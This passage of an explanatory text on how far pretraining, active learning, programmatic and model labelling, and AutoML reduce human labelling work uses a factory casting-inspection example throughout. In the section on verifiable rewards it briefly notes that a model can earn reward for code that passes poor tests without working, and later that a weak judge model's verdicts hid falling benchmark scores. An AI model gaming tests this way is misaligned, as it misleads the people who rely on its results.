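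*p*(*k*) = exp(−*d*<sub>*k*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*m*</sub> exp(−*d*<sub>*m*</sub>)

where *d*<sub>*k*</sub> is the squared distance from the new image's features to prototype *k*, and the sum covers all the categories.

Suppose an encoder produces two features. The three sound castings lie at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2), so their average is (1, 1). The three defective ones lie at (2, 3), (3, 1) and (4, 2), so their average is (3, 2). A new casting at (2.5, 1.5) has a squared distance of 2.5 from the sound prototype and 0.5 from the defective one. Its probability of being defective is e<sup>−0.5</sup> / (e<sup>−0.5</sup> + e<sup>−2.5</sup>), or about 88%. The inspector could add a third category, such as "dirty", by photographing a few examples and averaging their features, without retraining.

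Snell and colleagues tested the method on small photographs of everyday things, with five categories to choose from each time. It was right 49.4% of the time with one labelled example per category (five in total) and 68.2% with five (25 in total), compared with 20% for guessing. The categories were new to the encoder, but it had learned its features from 38,400 labelled images, 600 in each of 64 other categories. Self-supervised pretraining can now supply the features without most of those labels.

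Language models can learn from a few examples without any change to their weights. The user puts the examples in the prompt, followed by the new case, and the model continues the pattern. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularised this approach with GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They distinguished zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, from one-shot prompts, which add a single example, and few-shot prompts, which add as many as fit in the model's context window, usually 10 to 100.

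One test shows that examples can teach a model something. GPT-3 had to recover words with a random symbol inserted after each letter, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded 8% of the time with an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with 100. Examples made almost no difference on a set of school science questions, where it scored 51.4% without any and 51.5% with many.

On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 labelled examples per prompt, while BERT-Large, an older model, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000. However, the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0, and GPT-3 did no better than chance on one task, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For most tasks, the researchers drew 32 new examples for every test question, so the whole evaluation used far more than 32 labels. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020)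 points this out, but adds that the exact choice of examples had little effect on GPT-3's scores. Its own experiments used a fixed set of 32 labelled examples per task and up to 20,000 unlabelled ones.

The order and number of examples in a prompt can affect how well a model performs. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trained small models on artificial text and found that the order of the examples affected the results, and that no examples sometimes worked better than a few. For the language model in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024), the biggest gain came from the first four examples, and scores fell once there were eight or more, probably because the model handled long inputs badly. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that the method depends heavily on the quality of the prompt. People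 who improve a prompt by trying different versions and inspecting the results are still doing human iteration, but on sentences instead of hyperparameters. Brown and colleagues did this on the word-meaning task, where they tried several phrasings and none worked well.

### How many labels does pretraining save?

SimCLR gives the clearest early measurement of what pretraining adds, because Chen and colleagues compared training with and without it on the same labels. They pretrained a network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, without using its labels. Then they fine-tuned the network on 1% of the labels, about 13 per category. The right category was among its five best guesses 75.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a supervised network of the same design trained only on that 1%. A much wider SimCLR network reached 85.8%.

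With 10% of the labels, the standard network scored 87.8% with pretraining and 80.4% without, so the benefit shrank from 27 percentage points to about seven. Pretraining helps most when there are very few labels. Other ways of using unlabelled images were competitive. One method, which trains a model partly on its own predictions, reached 89.1% with 10% of the labels, slightly more than SimCLR with the standard network.

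A linear classifier using DINOv3's best frozen features picks the correct ImageNet category as its first choice 88.4% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the best SimCLR network. A 22-billion-weight model pretrained on billions of labelled images scored 89.5% under a slightly different procedure. Features pretrained without labels have therefore almost caught up with supervised ones on this test.

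But Siméoni and colleagues got the 88.4% by training the linear classifier on the whole labelled ImageNet training set. The result is evidence that one frozen model can serve many purposes. A factory couldn't use it to predict how DINOv3 would do with 60 labels.

### Which of the factory's labels disappear?

*SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) comes closest to the casting problem. In its most demanding setting, the system gets one photograph of a defect-free item for each type of product, no photographs of defects, and no training. It uses a frozen encoder, DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3.

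The program first makes 30 rotated copies of the sound photograph. The encoder divides every copy into small patches and computes features for each. The program then calculates the average, *μ*, and the main directions in which the features of sound patches vary, keeping enough directions to cover 99% of the variation. For a patch *x* from a new photograph, it measures what these directions can't account for:

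*S*(*x*) = ‖(*x* − *μ*) − *CC*<sup>T</sup>(*x* − *μ*)‖²

The columns of *C* are the main directions, and *CC*<sup>T</sup>(*x* − *μ*) is the part of the difference that lies along them. The rest of the difference is small for a patch of normal metal and should be large for a crack. The photograph's score is the average of the highest 1% of its patch scores.

The method reached an AUROC of 97.1% on the MVTec-AD benchmark, which covers 15 kinds of object and texture, and 93.2% on VisA, which has more complex defects. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen defective item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen defect-free one, so random guessing would get 50% and a perfect method 100%.

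If the castings behaved like these benchmarks, the factory could do without nearly all of its training labels. The inspector would choose a few castings that she is sure are sound and leave the other photographs unlabelled. That would take far less than 833 hours, and I expect it would work for obvious cracks. She would still have work to do that the AUROC figures don't reflect.

An unusual casting isn't necessarily defective. Under the rules in the gearbox study, castings with light scratches or oil residue pass inspection, though they may look very different from clean ones. The system can flag an unusual patch, but an inspector still has to label enough unusual but acceptable castings to measure how often the system would reject them, and perhaps to train a second step that lets them through.

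The factory also has to choose a threshold score above which it rejects a casting, and AUROC doesn't provide one. Suppose that at some threshold the system catches 95% of defects and wrongly rejects 10% of sound castings, which is compatible with an AUROC of 97%. If 2% of the 100,000 castings are defective, the system rejects 1,900 of the 2,000 defective castings and 9,800 sound ones, so more than four-fifths of the rejected castings are sound.

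*AD-DINOv3* (2025) tests a method that finds defects without reference photographs of the product. On VisA, its pixel-level AUROC was 95.6%, but its pixel-level F1 score was only 37.7%. On MVTec-AD, the figures were 91.6% and 50.1%. Defective pixels are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

That leaves the test set, which Ng suggested some developers might skip. To be fairly confident that the system misses fewer than 3% of defects, the factory would need to test it on about 100 defective castings, and the system would have to catch them all. A system that missed 3% would catch all 100 only about 5% of the time. At a defect rate of 2%, the inspector would have to judge roughly 5,000 randomly chosen photographs to find 100 defects, which would take about 42 hours. She could collect defective castings faster from the scrap bin, but then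 the test would contain only the kinds of defect that people already catch.

So the saving in this example is about 95%, and most of what remains goes into checking. Skipping the test may be reasonable for a photo-sorting app, where an error does little harm, but it is much harder to defend for a pump part. Lendering and colleagues also needed labelled defects, because they couldn't have reported an AUROC without them.

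### When the new data look different

Frozen features work if the new images have something in common with the pretraining images. Medicine is a hard test of this because most of DINOv3's training data came from Instagram, where PET scans are rare. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the encoder frozen and trained small add-ons for tasks on data ranging from chest X-rays to surgical video.

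On several tasks, DINOv3 outperformed models built specifically for medical images, although it had never been adapted to medicine. Its features were noticeably worse on microscope slides of whole tissue samples, electron microscopy and PET scans, which show chemical activity in the body. Neither larger versions of DINOv3 nor finer image resolution reliably improved results, so a hospital can't count on a larger version to work well on images that a smaller one handles poorly.

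Labels were essential in this study too. One of its X-ray datasets contains 112,120 images labelled for 14 diseases, and the researchers used labelled data both to train the add-ons and to find where the features failed. A frozen encoder's output does not show that its features suit X-rays better than tissue slides.

Ordinary photographs of castings are probably close enough to everyday pictures. X-ray images of the same castings, which a factory might use to find hidden pores, are riskier. Dupoux and colleagues stress that a good match can also get worse over time. They regard the split between general pretraining and task-specific fine-tuning as a first step in the right direction, but say it still takes considerable human involvement and doesn't guarantee success on new data.

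### Human choices inside self-supervised training

Siméoni and colleagues describe self-supervised learning as "requiring no human intervention", which is true of the labels, but their account includes many human decisions about the data. They started with about 17 billion public Instagram images, and a program grouped these by similarity and drew a balanced selection of 1.689 billion. For another part of the data, they chose existing datasets as seeds and had a program retrieve similar images. They also mixed in ImageNet, which supplied the whole batch in 10% of training steps. Training ignored the ImageNet labels, but people had already selected and sorted those photographs.

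These choices improved accuracy in shorter trial runs. With a linear classifier, a model trained on the raw pool scored 84.8% on ImageNet, and one trained on the final mixture scored 87.2%. The gap was much wider on iNaturalist, a dataset for telling species apart, where the scores were 70.1% and 87.0%.

The task generator contains human knowledge as well. Chen and colleagues found that with cropping alone, two pieces of the same photograph usually share similar colours, so a network can match them by colour and learn little else. To prevent this, they also distorted the colours. But a model that learns to ignore an alteration may lose information that somebody needs. Using the encoder's features *h*, another network correctly identified an image's rotation 67.6% of the time. Using *z*, where the loss applies, it was right 25.6% of the time, hardly better than guessing among four rotations.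 Engineers therefore discard *z* after training and keep *h*.

For castings, blurring could teach a model to ignore hairline cracks, and a model taught to ignore colour differences could miss the bluish tint from overheating. SubspaceAD, which does no training, has a smaller version of the same problem. It rotates the reference photographs for every type of product except the transistor, and somebody had to know that the transistor's orientation matters.

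People also need labels to find out whether pretraining is going well, because the model that does best on the pretraining task may not have the most useful features. In one SimCLR experiment, a network picked the matching version of an image 92.1% of the time, but its features reached only 57.0% accuracy on ImageNet. With different settings, the network picked the match only 87.8% of the time, but its features reached 64.4%.

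During training of the large DINOv3 model, its ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but its ability to outline objects declined after about 200,000 steps. In a classic case of human iteration, specialists at Meta discovered the decline from labelled tests, looked at maps of which patches the model treated as similar, and invented an additional loss term that keeps those similarities close to those of an earlier version of the model.

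People still make these decisions, but only once. Thousands of factories can download the result, so the human work per casting model becomes tiny. Self-supervised learning is therefore a great success at reducing labour, but it is weaker evidence that the choice of what to learn from will soon be automated.

### Human feedback and automatic checkers

Language models need further training after pretraining, because continuing a text plausibly isn't the same as answering a question well. One common method brings people back in. They read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*, such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

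*p*(A over B) = *σ*( *r*(A) − *r*(B) )

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Each comparison is a label, even though nobody has written a correct answer. Other models can do some of this judging, just as they can write labels.

The most serious reply to this comes from reinforcement learning with automatically verified rewards. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the model's answer by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In a widely used version, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes each attempt more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the average for those attempts. If two of eight attempts succeed,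 the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.

No person has to read any of the eight attempts. A single problem can yield thousands of graded answers, and the model doesn't have to imitate labelled examples. For tasks of this kind, progress no longer seems to depend on a supply of human labels.

The method still needs people to provide the problems and either the solutions or the tests, though with much less human input per answer. If a test is poor, the model earns rewards for code that passes but doesn't work correctly. The model also has to succeed occasionally, because if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

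The larger limit is that many tasks have no checker. Dupoux and colleagues write that learning from action depends on well-specified rewards, which are rarely available outside artificial settings. Amodei has remarked that skills carry over from verifiable tasks to others, which would be a way around this limit. Practice in mathematics might conceivably make a model better at judging scratches, but the factory would need labelled castings to find out.

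A test rig could automate part of the checking. It can pump air into a casting and measure whether pressure drops, which reliably shows whether any cracks go right through the wall. The test can run at any hour without an inspector. It can't be used to judge scratches on the surface, and an engineer still has to decide how much leakage is too much.

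## Selecting, labelling and cleaning data by machine

Pretraining cuts the number of labels the casting project needs, but someone still has to choose which photographs to label, label them, and find the wrong labels. Software can do part of each job.

### The active-learning loop

Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes the usual version of active learning, which starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones:

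1. The program trains a model on the labelled examples.
2. It scores every example in the pool by how informative a label for it would probably be.
3. A person labels the example with the highest score.
4. The program adds that example to the labelled set and starts again, until the labelling budget runs out.

The simplest score is the model's uncertainty, which entropy measures:

*H*(*x*) = −Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*(*y* | *x*) ln *p*(*y* | *x*)

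Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to category *y* for photograph *x*, and the sum covers all the categories. If the predicted chance of a defect is 50%, the entropy is 0.69. At 90% it is 0.33, and at 99% it is 0.06. With only two categories, the program picks the casting whose probability of a defect is closest to 50%. When Settles sorted messages about baseball from messages about hockey, labelling 30 messages chosen this way gave an accuracy of 81.0%, compared with 73.0% for 30 chosen at random.

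Entropy can't tell an unfamiliar casting from a truly borderline one, but a committee of models can. The program trains several models on the same labels, for example from different random starting weights, and measures how far their predictions lie from the committee's average prediction, *p̄*:

*D*(*x*) = (1/*C*) Σ<sub>*c*</sub> Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *p*<sub>*c*</sub>(*y* | *x*) ln [ *p*<sub>*c*</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *p̄*(*y* | *x*) ]

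*C* is the number of models. If one of two models gives a casting a 95% chance of a defect and the other gives it 5%, the average is 50% and *D* is 0.49. A label would show which model is wrong. If both models give 50%, the entropy of the average is the same but *D* is zero. Both models rate the casting as borderline, and labelling it would probably improve them less.

With either score, the program can waste the inspector's time on irrelevant photographs, such as one of a glove. Settles describes a remedy, which is to multiply the score by the photograph's average similarity to the rest of the pool. If the glove photograph has an entropy of 0.69 and an average similarity of 0.1, and a photograph of a scratched casting has 0.50 and 0.6, the products are 0.07 and 0.30, so the program picks the casting.

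### Finding a cut-off with ten labels

The textbook example shows how much labelling active learning can save under ideal conditions. A gauge has ranked 1,023 castings by crack length. Castings with cracks up to some unknown length are sound, and the rest are defective. The inspector who labels them never makes a mistake.

She first judges the middle casting, number 512. If it is sound, so are all the castings with shorter cracks, and only 511 remain in doubt. She then judges the middle one of those, number 768, and continues in the same way. Each label removes more than half of the castings in doubt, taking the number from 1,023 to 511, then 255, and finally to 0 after ten labels. If she judged them in random order, she would need about 683 labels on average to reach the two castings on either side of the cut-off. At 30 seconds per label, the first method takes five minutes and the second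 almost six hours.

The advantage grows with the size of the collection. Hanneke's *Activized Learning* (2011) gives an upper bound of log<sub>2</sub>(*m*) + 1 labels for *m* examples, so a million castings would need about 20 labels.

### Wrong labels, second boundaries and poor starts

Bisection is fragile because every answer permanently rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose that all castings beyond number 300 are defective, but the inspector mistakenly labels number 512 sound. The search never returns to the first half, so it classifies everything up to 512 as sound, including 212 defective castings. If the inspector is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in ten labels is 65%.

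A more careful search keeps a probability for every possible cut-off, asks about the casting that splits the total probability in half, and shifts the probabilities after each answer without ever ruling anything out completely. *An Efficient Noisy Binary Search in Graphs via Median Approximation* (2020) puts the number of labels for searches of this kind at roughly

log<sub>2</sub> *n* / (1 − *H*<sub>2</sub>(*p*))

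where *n* is the number of possible cut-offs, *p* is the share of wrong answers and *H*<sub>2</sub> is their entropy, this time with logarithms to base 2. With 10% wrong answers, the castings would need about 19 labels instead of ten. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that no method can avoid this cost, and its formula adds about five more labels if the inspector accepts only a 1% risk of a wrong cut-off. These formulas are exact only for very long lists, but 24 labels is still a tiny number.

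*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses a cruder remedy: asking each question several times and taking the majority answer. To keep the overall risk below 1%, the inspector would have to judge each of the ten castings nine times, giving 90 labels. Both remedies assume that her mistakes are independent, but she may misjudge a difficult casting the same way every time, and bisection sends her increasingly difficult castings as it approaches the cut-off.

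A second boundary can reduce the advantage of active learning more than noise does. Suppose the castings are in order of production, and a furnace fault spoiled 20 in a row. A sound casting in the middle of the list doesn't show which half to search. The inspector first has to find a spoiled one by labelling at random, which takes about 49 labels on average, before she can find the two ends of the bad stretch by bisection. If the fault had spoiled only one casting, finding it would take 512 labels on average. Hanneke notes that in the worst case, active learning does no better than random selection on problems of this form.

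Choosing which photographs to label is harder still, because photographs have thousands of features and no natural order. Settles reports that even when the boundary is a straight line through several features, choosing which examples to label is, in the worst case, no better than labelling at random. A model may then need twice as many labels to halve its error rate, whereas bisection needs one more.

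Hanneke also proved that any ordinary learning method can be converted into an active one that needs far fewer labels as the permitted error approaches zero, provided the labels contain no errors and the family of possible models isn't too complex. The theorem excludes only trivial cases, in which there is little to save. But it does not guarantee a saving at the accuracy a factory needs.

Active learning also depends on the model that selects the samples, and a model trained on only a few has little basis for selecting more. In *Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation* (2025), which trained networks to estimate properties of blood flow, random selection worked best with 4 to 32 training samples, while the active strategies did better with 64 and 128.

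Even when active learning works, it mostly saves training labels. Hanneke notes that it can take far more labels to verify that a classifier is good than to find it. The program deliberately picks unusual castings, so the classifier's error rate on them is a poor guide to its error rate on the production line. The inspector therefore still has to label the 5,000 or so random photographs for the test set.

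### Does active learning beat random selection?

Active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to label, improves accuracy only slightly on standard image collections. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) compared the best-known methods on three datasets of small pictures and indoor or outdoor scenes, repeating every experiment 20 times. Active learning improved average accuracy by 1–4% over random selection, while pretraining and random alterations of the labelled images improved it by up to 60%. Some active-learning methods still added a small gain to the best combination of those techniques, though the methods that worked were about equally good. Active learning also needed 20 to 60 training runs instead of one, because the program trains a new model after each batch of labels.

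Clever data selection may add little after strong pretraining. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained language models on preferences between pairs of answers. They tested an active method that picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers that the model rated furthest apart. This method gave little or no improvement over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per cycle. It did make training more stable for one small model, whose benchmark scores collapsed in some runs with random pairs. The study tested only one active method, on models of up to seven billion weights, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

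Other recent comparisons show mixed results. In *An Active Learning Framework for Data-Efficient, Human-in-the-Loop Enzyme Function Prediction* (2026), no selection strategy consistently beat standard training, and the average F1 score was 0.042 lower. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports that a model for scoring the steps in a chain of reasoning performed significantly better when trained on 256,000 actively selected examples than on the same number drawn at random from a pool of over a million.

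Whether active learning beats random selection can depend on how researchers measure error. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) concerns the design of rubber channels that guide car windows. With about 76,000 labels, active learning had a 37% lower squared error than the best random selection, which used 60,000 labels, but its average absolute error was about 25% higher. Squaring gives large mistakes more weight, so the actively trained model probably made fewer large mistakes and more small ones. A manufacturer might well prefer that, but somebody has to decide which kind of mistake matters more.

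Some published gains could also result from a weak comparison. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that the published performance of random selection varies by up to 13% between studies that use the same dataset and settings. This variation is several times the gain Werner and colleagues measured, so a single random run is a poor baseline.

In CIFAR-10, one of Werner and colleagues' datasets, all ten categories have equal numbers of pictures, but in the casting project only 2% of castings are defective, so labelling 100 at random would yield about two defects. A program that finds more of them could help a lot, provided its first model can recognise any defects. The saving in hours would be smaller than the saving in labels, because castings that are hard for the model to classify will often be hard for the inspector too, and so take longer to label. Settles found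 that methods which ignore such differences in labelling time may do no better than random selection.

### Labels from written rules

In active learning, a person still has to supply every label. With programmatic labelling, experts write short rules, and software applies them to the whole collection. The best-known system is Snorkel, which researchers at Stanford University published in 2017. Each rule assigns a category to an example or abstains. Snorkel estimates how accurate each rule is, combines the rules' outputs into a probability for each example, and trains an ordinary model on those probabilities. This model can then classify examples on which all the rules abstain.

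The clever part is estimating accuracy without correct answers. Suppose three rules sort castings by the result of a leak test, the length of the longest dark line and the weight of the part. None abstains, each is equally accurate on sound and defective castings, and their mistakes are independent. For rules *i* and *j* with accuracies *a*<sub>*i*</sub> and *a*<sub>*j*</sub>, let *E*<sub>*ij*</sub> be the share of castings on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Then

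*E*<sub>*ij*</sub> = (2*a*<sub>*i*</sub> − 1)(2*a*<sub>*j*</sub> − 1)

and therefore

(2*a*<sub>1</sub> − 1)² = *E*<sub>12</sub> *E*<sub>13</sub> / *E*<sub>23</sub>

If the first two rules agree on 66% of castings, *E*<sub>12</sub> is 0.32. If the first and third agree on 58% and the second and third on 54%, *E*<sub>13</sub> is 0.16 and *E*<sub>23</sub> is 0.08. The right-hand side is then 0.64, so 2*a*<sub>1</sub> − 1 is 0.8, and the leak test is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives accuracies of 70% for the dark-line rule and 60% for the weight rule.

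To combine the votes, the software adds ln [*a*/(1 − *a*)] for every rule that votes "defective" and subtracts it for every rule that votes "sound". If the leak test votes "defective" and the others vote "sound", the total is 2.20 − 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.94, which corresponds to a 72% chance of a defect. But that assumes half of all castings are defective. If only 2% are, the same votes give a chance of about 5%, so the software also needs a reasonable estimate of the defect rate.

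Programmatic labelling replaces thousands of individual judgements with a few rules. If the definition of "defective" changes, it may be enough to edit a rule and run the software again. The method works best where experts can express their reasons in words or measurements. One weakness is that the software assumes the rules make independent errors. If two rules both mistake shadows for cracks, their agreement leads the software to overestimate the accuracy of both.

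### Labels from models

Software can also label examples with a model's own predictions. In self-training, which Settles describes as a complement to uncertainty sampling, the model labels the unlabelled examples and adds its most confident predictions to its training set. The developers then retrain it and repeat the process. In a factory, the inspector could label the castings the model is least sure about, and the model could label the rest.

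High average accuracy isn't enough to make it safe to train on a model's labels. A model that labels 90,000 castings with 99% accuracy gets 900 wrong. If most of those are missed defects, nearly half of the factory's 2,000 defective castings are labelled sound in the new training set, and the next model learns to pass them. Co-training reduces the danger by using two models with different information, such as photographs and ultrasound scans. Each model labels examples for the other, so a defect invisible in photographs may still get the right label.

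A large language model can label the data instead, especially if the data is text. Developers write a definition of each category, have the model apply it, and train a smaller, cheaper classifier on the resulting labels. *LLM on a Budget* (2025) combines this with active learning so that developers buy fewer labels from the large model. On the harder of two text collections, one type of small classifier reached 75% accuracy with 2,200 examples selected by active learning, but did not reach it with random selection even after using all 6,150.

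Agreement with experts is the obvious way to judge such an annotator, but when defects are rare, raw agreement misleads just as accuracy does. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement *P*<sub>o</sub> with the agreement expected by chance, *P*<sub>e</sub>:

*κ* = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

A model that labels everything "sound" gets 98% for both numbers and a *κ* of 0, while perfect agreement gives a *κ* of 1. Inspectors don't always agree with each other, so a fair test also checks whether the language model matches one inspector about as well as another inspector does.

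The kind of labelling mistake matters as much as the number of mistakes. Random errors in labelling castings partly cancel out over many examples, but if an annotator always labels oil stains as cracks, adding more labels reinforces the mistake. Oh and colleagues used several models, from a small, weak one to versions of GPT-5, to choose the better of two answers, then trained language models on those choices. When the weak model was the judge, it often rated the trained models' answers above the original model's more than 90% of the time. Yet accuracy on ordinary benchmarks sometimes fell by more than ten percentage points, which the judge's verdicts alone would not have revealed.

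Language models save labelling work where a sample of expert labels shows that the models apply the definition properly. The experts have to label that sample without seeing the model's answers, or they may just accept them.

### Finding wrong labels

Confident learning is a method for finding label errors made by people, rules or models. It generalises the gearbox researchers' method of comparing their labels with predictions from models that had not trained on the same images. The program first uses such predictions to estimate the probability that each example belongs to each category. It then sets a threshold for each category, equal to the average probability of that category among the examples labelled with it. It flags an example if the probability of a category other than its label reaches that category's threshold.

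Suppose that castings labelled "defective" have an average defect probability of 0.70, and castings labelled "sound" have an average probability of 0.95 of being sound. The program uses these averages as thresholds. It flags a casting labelled "sound" if its defect probability is 0.75, but not one labelled "defective" whose probability of being sound is 0.85, even though the model would classify it as sound. Separate thresholds allow for a model that is usually more confident about the common category. The program can also estimate which labelling mistakes are most frequent by counting the flags for each pair of categories.

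Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied the method to the test sets of ten widely used benchmarks in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and at least 6% in the ImageNet validation set. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 94%, and two models that differ by one percentage point may be ranked in the wrong order. Crowd workers checked the flagged examples and confirmed only about half as errors. A program that automatically changed every flagged label would have introduced roughly as many mistakes as it removed.

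The method is much weaker against consistent errors. If the inspector always passes a certain kind of crack, the model learns to pass it too, so its predictions match her labels.

### Removing duplicates and low-quality data

Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies of a text, a program can break each document into short phrases and calculate the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of phrases that two documents share divided by the number that appear in either. If they share 80 phrases out of 120, the similarity is 0.67. Comparing every pair in a collection of a billion pages this way would take far too long, so the program uses MinHash, which gives every phrase a random number and keeps only the smallest number in each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity. With 100 sets of random numbers, the two documents in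 the example would match about 67 times, so the program can estimate their similarity without comparing the full texts.

A program can find duplicate photographs by comparing features from a pretrained encoder. Removing duplicates matters most between the training and test sets, because a photograph the model has already memorised does not test how well it handles new ones. But two different castings from the same mould can look almost identical, so a person has to decide how similar two photographs must be to count as duplicates.

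Quality filters are usually classifiers too. Brown and colleagues trained one for GPT-3 to tell a trusted collection of writing from ordinary web pages, and kept mostly the pages that resembled the trusted ones. They let some lower-scoring pages through for variety. Filtering reduced the web data from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, which no group of people could have done by reading. The human judgement is in the choice of the trusted collection. If a factory trained a filter on well-lit photographs of castings, it might throw out most of the night shift's pictures, and a model trained on the rest would not work at night.

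### Agents that repair tables

Language-model agents can make more varied repairs because they can read column names, write code for a particular fault and inspect the result. *Trustworthy Self-Composable Big-Data-as-a-Service* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Lamichhane, 2026) describes a system in which one agent looks for missing values, duplicate records, inconsistent formats and outliers, while others construct features, train models and monitor the result. The system can send important cleaning decisions to a person for approval before carrying them out.

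On three classification datasets the system reached an average F1 score of 0.662, compared with 0.652 for a single language-model agent, 0.644 for AutoML alone and 0.563 for a manually designed pipeline. These scores are weak evidence about cleaning because the researchers used synthetic tables, added the faults themselves and did not score cleaning separately from the other steps. The system's lead of 0.01 over the single agent comes from a run with one random seed.

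*Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (Bendinelli and colleagues, 2025) tested cleaning more directly. Its agents could correct impossible values and outliers by looking at the rest of the row, but struggled with errors that show up only as a pattern across many rows. Such an agent might notice that a casting weighs 48 kilograms when it should weigh 4.8, but would be less likely to notice that every casting from the night shift is 3% too light because somebody set the scale wrongly. Agents have improved a great deal since then and could run a check for differences between shifts. They would still need a reason to suspect the scale rather than the castings, and that information may exist only on the factory floor.

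### What is left for people

Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues reviewed 45 agent systems in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) and found that most concentrate on exploring data and building models. Few help to work out what an organisation needs, which includes defining the categories. The review covers only systems built by 2025, and newer agents can probably draft a sensible definition of "defective" from a part's specification. But if the specification doesn't mention light scratches, someone has to ask the customer whether they are acceptable.

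More labels alone are not enough for ambiguous cases either. If every model in a committee gives a casting a 50% chance of being defective, or two experienced inspectors disagree about it, the rule may not cover it. A language model can pick one answer and apply it consistently, but this hides the disagreement in the data without resolving it. Software can help by collecting the disputed castings so that the people responsible can settle them together and rewrite the rule.

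Missing data are the hardest problem to detect from inside a dataset. Active learning can only choose from photographs already in the pool. Some programs create their own examples, with mixed results. Settles describes an early attempt in which a network generated images of handwritten characters for people to label, but many were meaningless hybrids. He also describes a "robot scientist" that designed experiments on yeast, carried them out with a laboratory robot and recorded whether the yeast grew. It cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with random experiments. Because the labels came from the experiments, the program could gather evidence that no existing dataset contained. A casting factory could run similar experiments to learn about leaks, but they would hardly show what customers think of scratches.

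For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners working in areas such as health, farming and conservation in India, East and West Africa and the United States. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", a problem that begins in the data, goes unnoticed and causes compounding damage later. Typical causes included sensors that moved or got dirty, labels from people without the necessary expertise, and poor records of how the data was collected. Many teams discovered the problem only after release, when they had to collect the data again or abandon the project.

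The interviews predate today's language models, which could have helped with the poor records and some of the labelling. But a program that sees only a sensor's readings may be unable to tell dirt on the lens from a change in the weather. For problems of this kind, visiting the site is often more useful than going through the data again.

AI companies' demand for human data work has moved towards experts. They pay outside suppliers for the training environments that Patel described, and in October 2025 investors valued Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade training material, at $10 billion. That valuation reflects investors' hopes and is poor evidence of how long the work will last, but it does suggest that the companies best placed to automate human judgement still found it worth paying for, even with cheaper machine labels available. They were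 buying tasks and grading standards that their own models could not yet supply reliably.

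## Choosing a model and its settings by search

Once the castings have labels, someone has to choose a learning algorithm and its settings. Researchers automated much of this job years before today's agents, because a program can compare two candidates by their validation scores without an inspector's help. The early methods tuned a few settings, while later ones also design networks and write code. Some recent models work without a search.

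### Algorithms and settings in one search

Suppose the factory also records 30 measurements for every casting, such as the temperature of the molten metal and the cooling time, and wants to predict defects from these measurements. The Weka software library alone offered 39 algorithms for the job in 2012. If the team tried all 39 with their default settings and tuned only the winner, it could miss an algorithm that does badly with default settings but would be the best after tuning.

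Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, merged the two choices into one task, which they named the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem, or CASH:

*A*\*, *λ*\* = arg min<sub>*j*, *λ*</sub> (1/*k*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *L*( *A*<sup>(*j*)</sup><sub>*λ*</sub>, *D*<sub>train</sub><sup>(*i*)</sup>, *D*<sub>valid</sub><sup>(*i*)</sup> )

Here *A*<sup>(*j*)</sup> is the *j*-th algorithm, *λ* is a complete set of hyperparameters for it, and *L* is its error rate. In cross-validation, the program divides the training data into *k* parts, or folds, and trains the algorithm *k* times, each time holding back a different fold for scoring and training on the rest. The solution is the algorithm and hyperparameters with the lowest average error.

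The search program treats the choice of algorithm as another hyperparameter, which determines which of the others matter. For example, the maximum depth of a decision tree has no effect if the chosen algorithm is a neural network. Auto-WEKA's search space contains 786 hyperparameters, and it would have more than 10<sup>47</sup> combinations even if each hyperparameter were limited to at most ten values.

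The formula takes the data and *L* as given. Nguyen (2024), in *Efficient tuning of automated machine learning pipelines*, says that experts who know the data usually collect and join it by hand, and that an expert picks the measure of success. If *L* gives equal weight to a false accept and a false reject, even a perfect search will produce a casting model that the plant manager doesn't want.

### Bayesian optimisation

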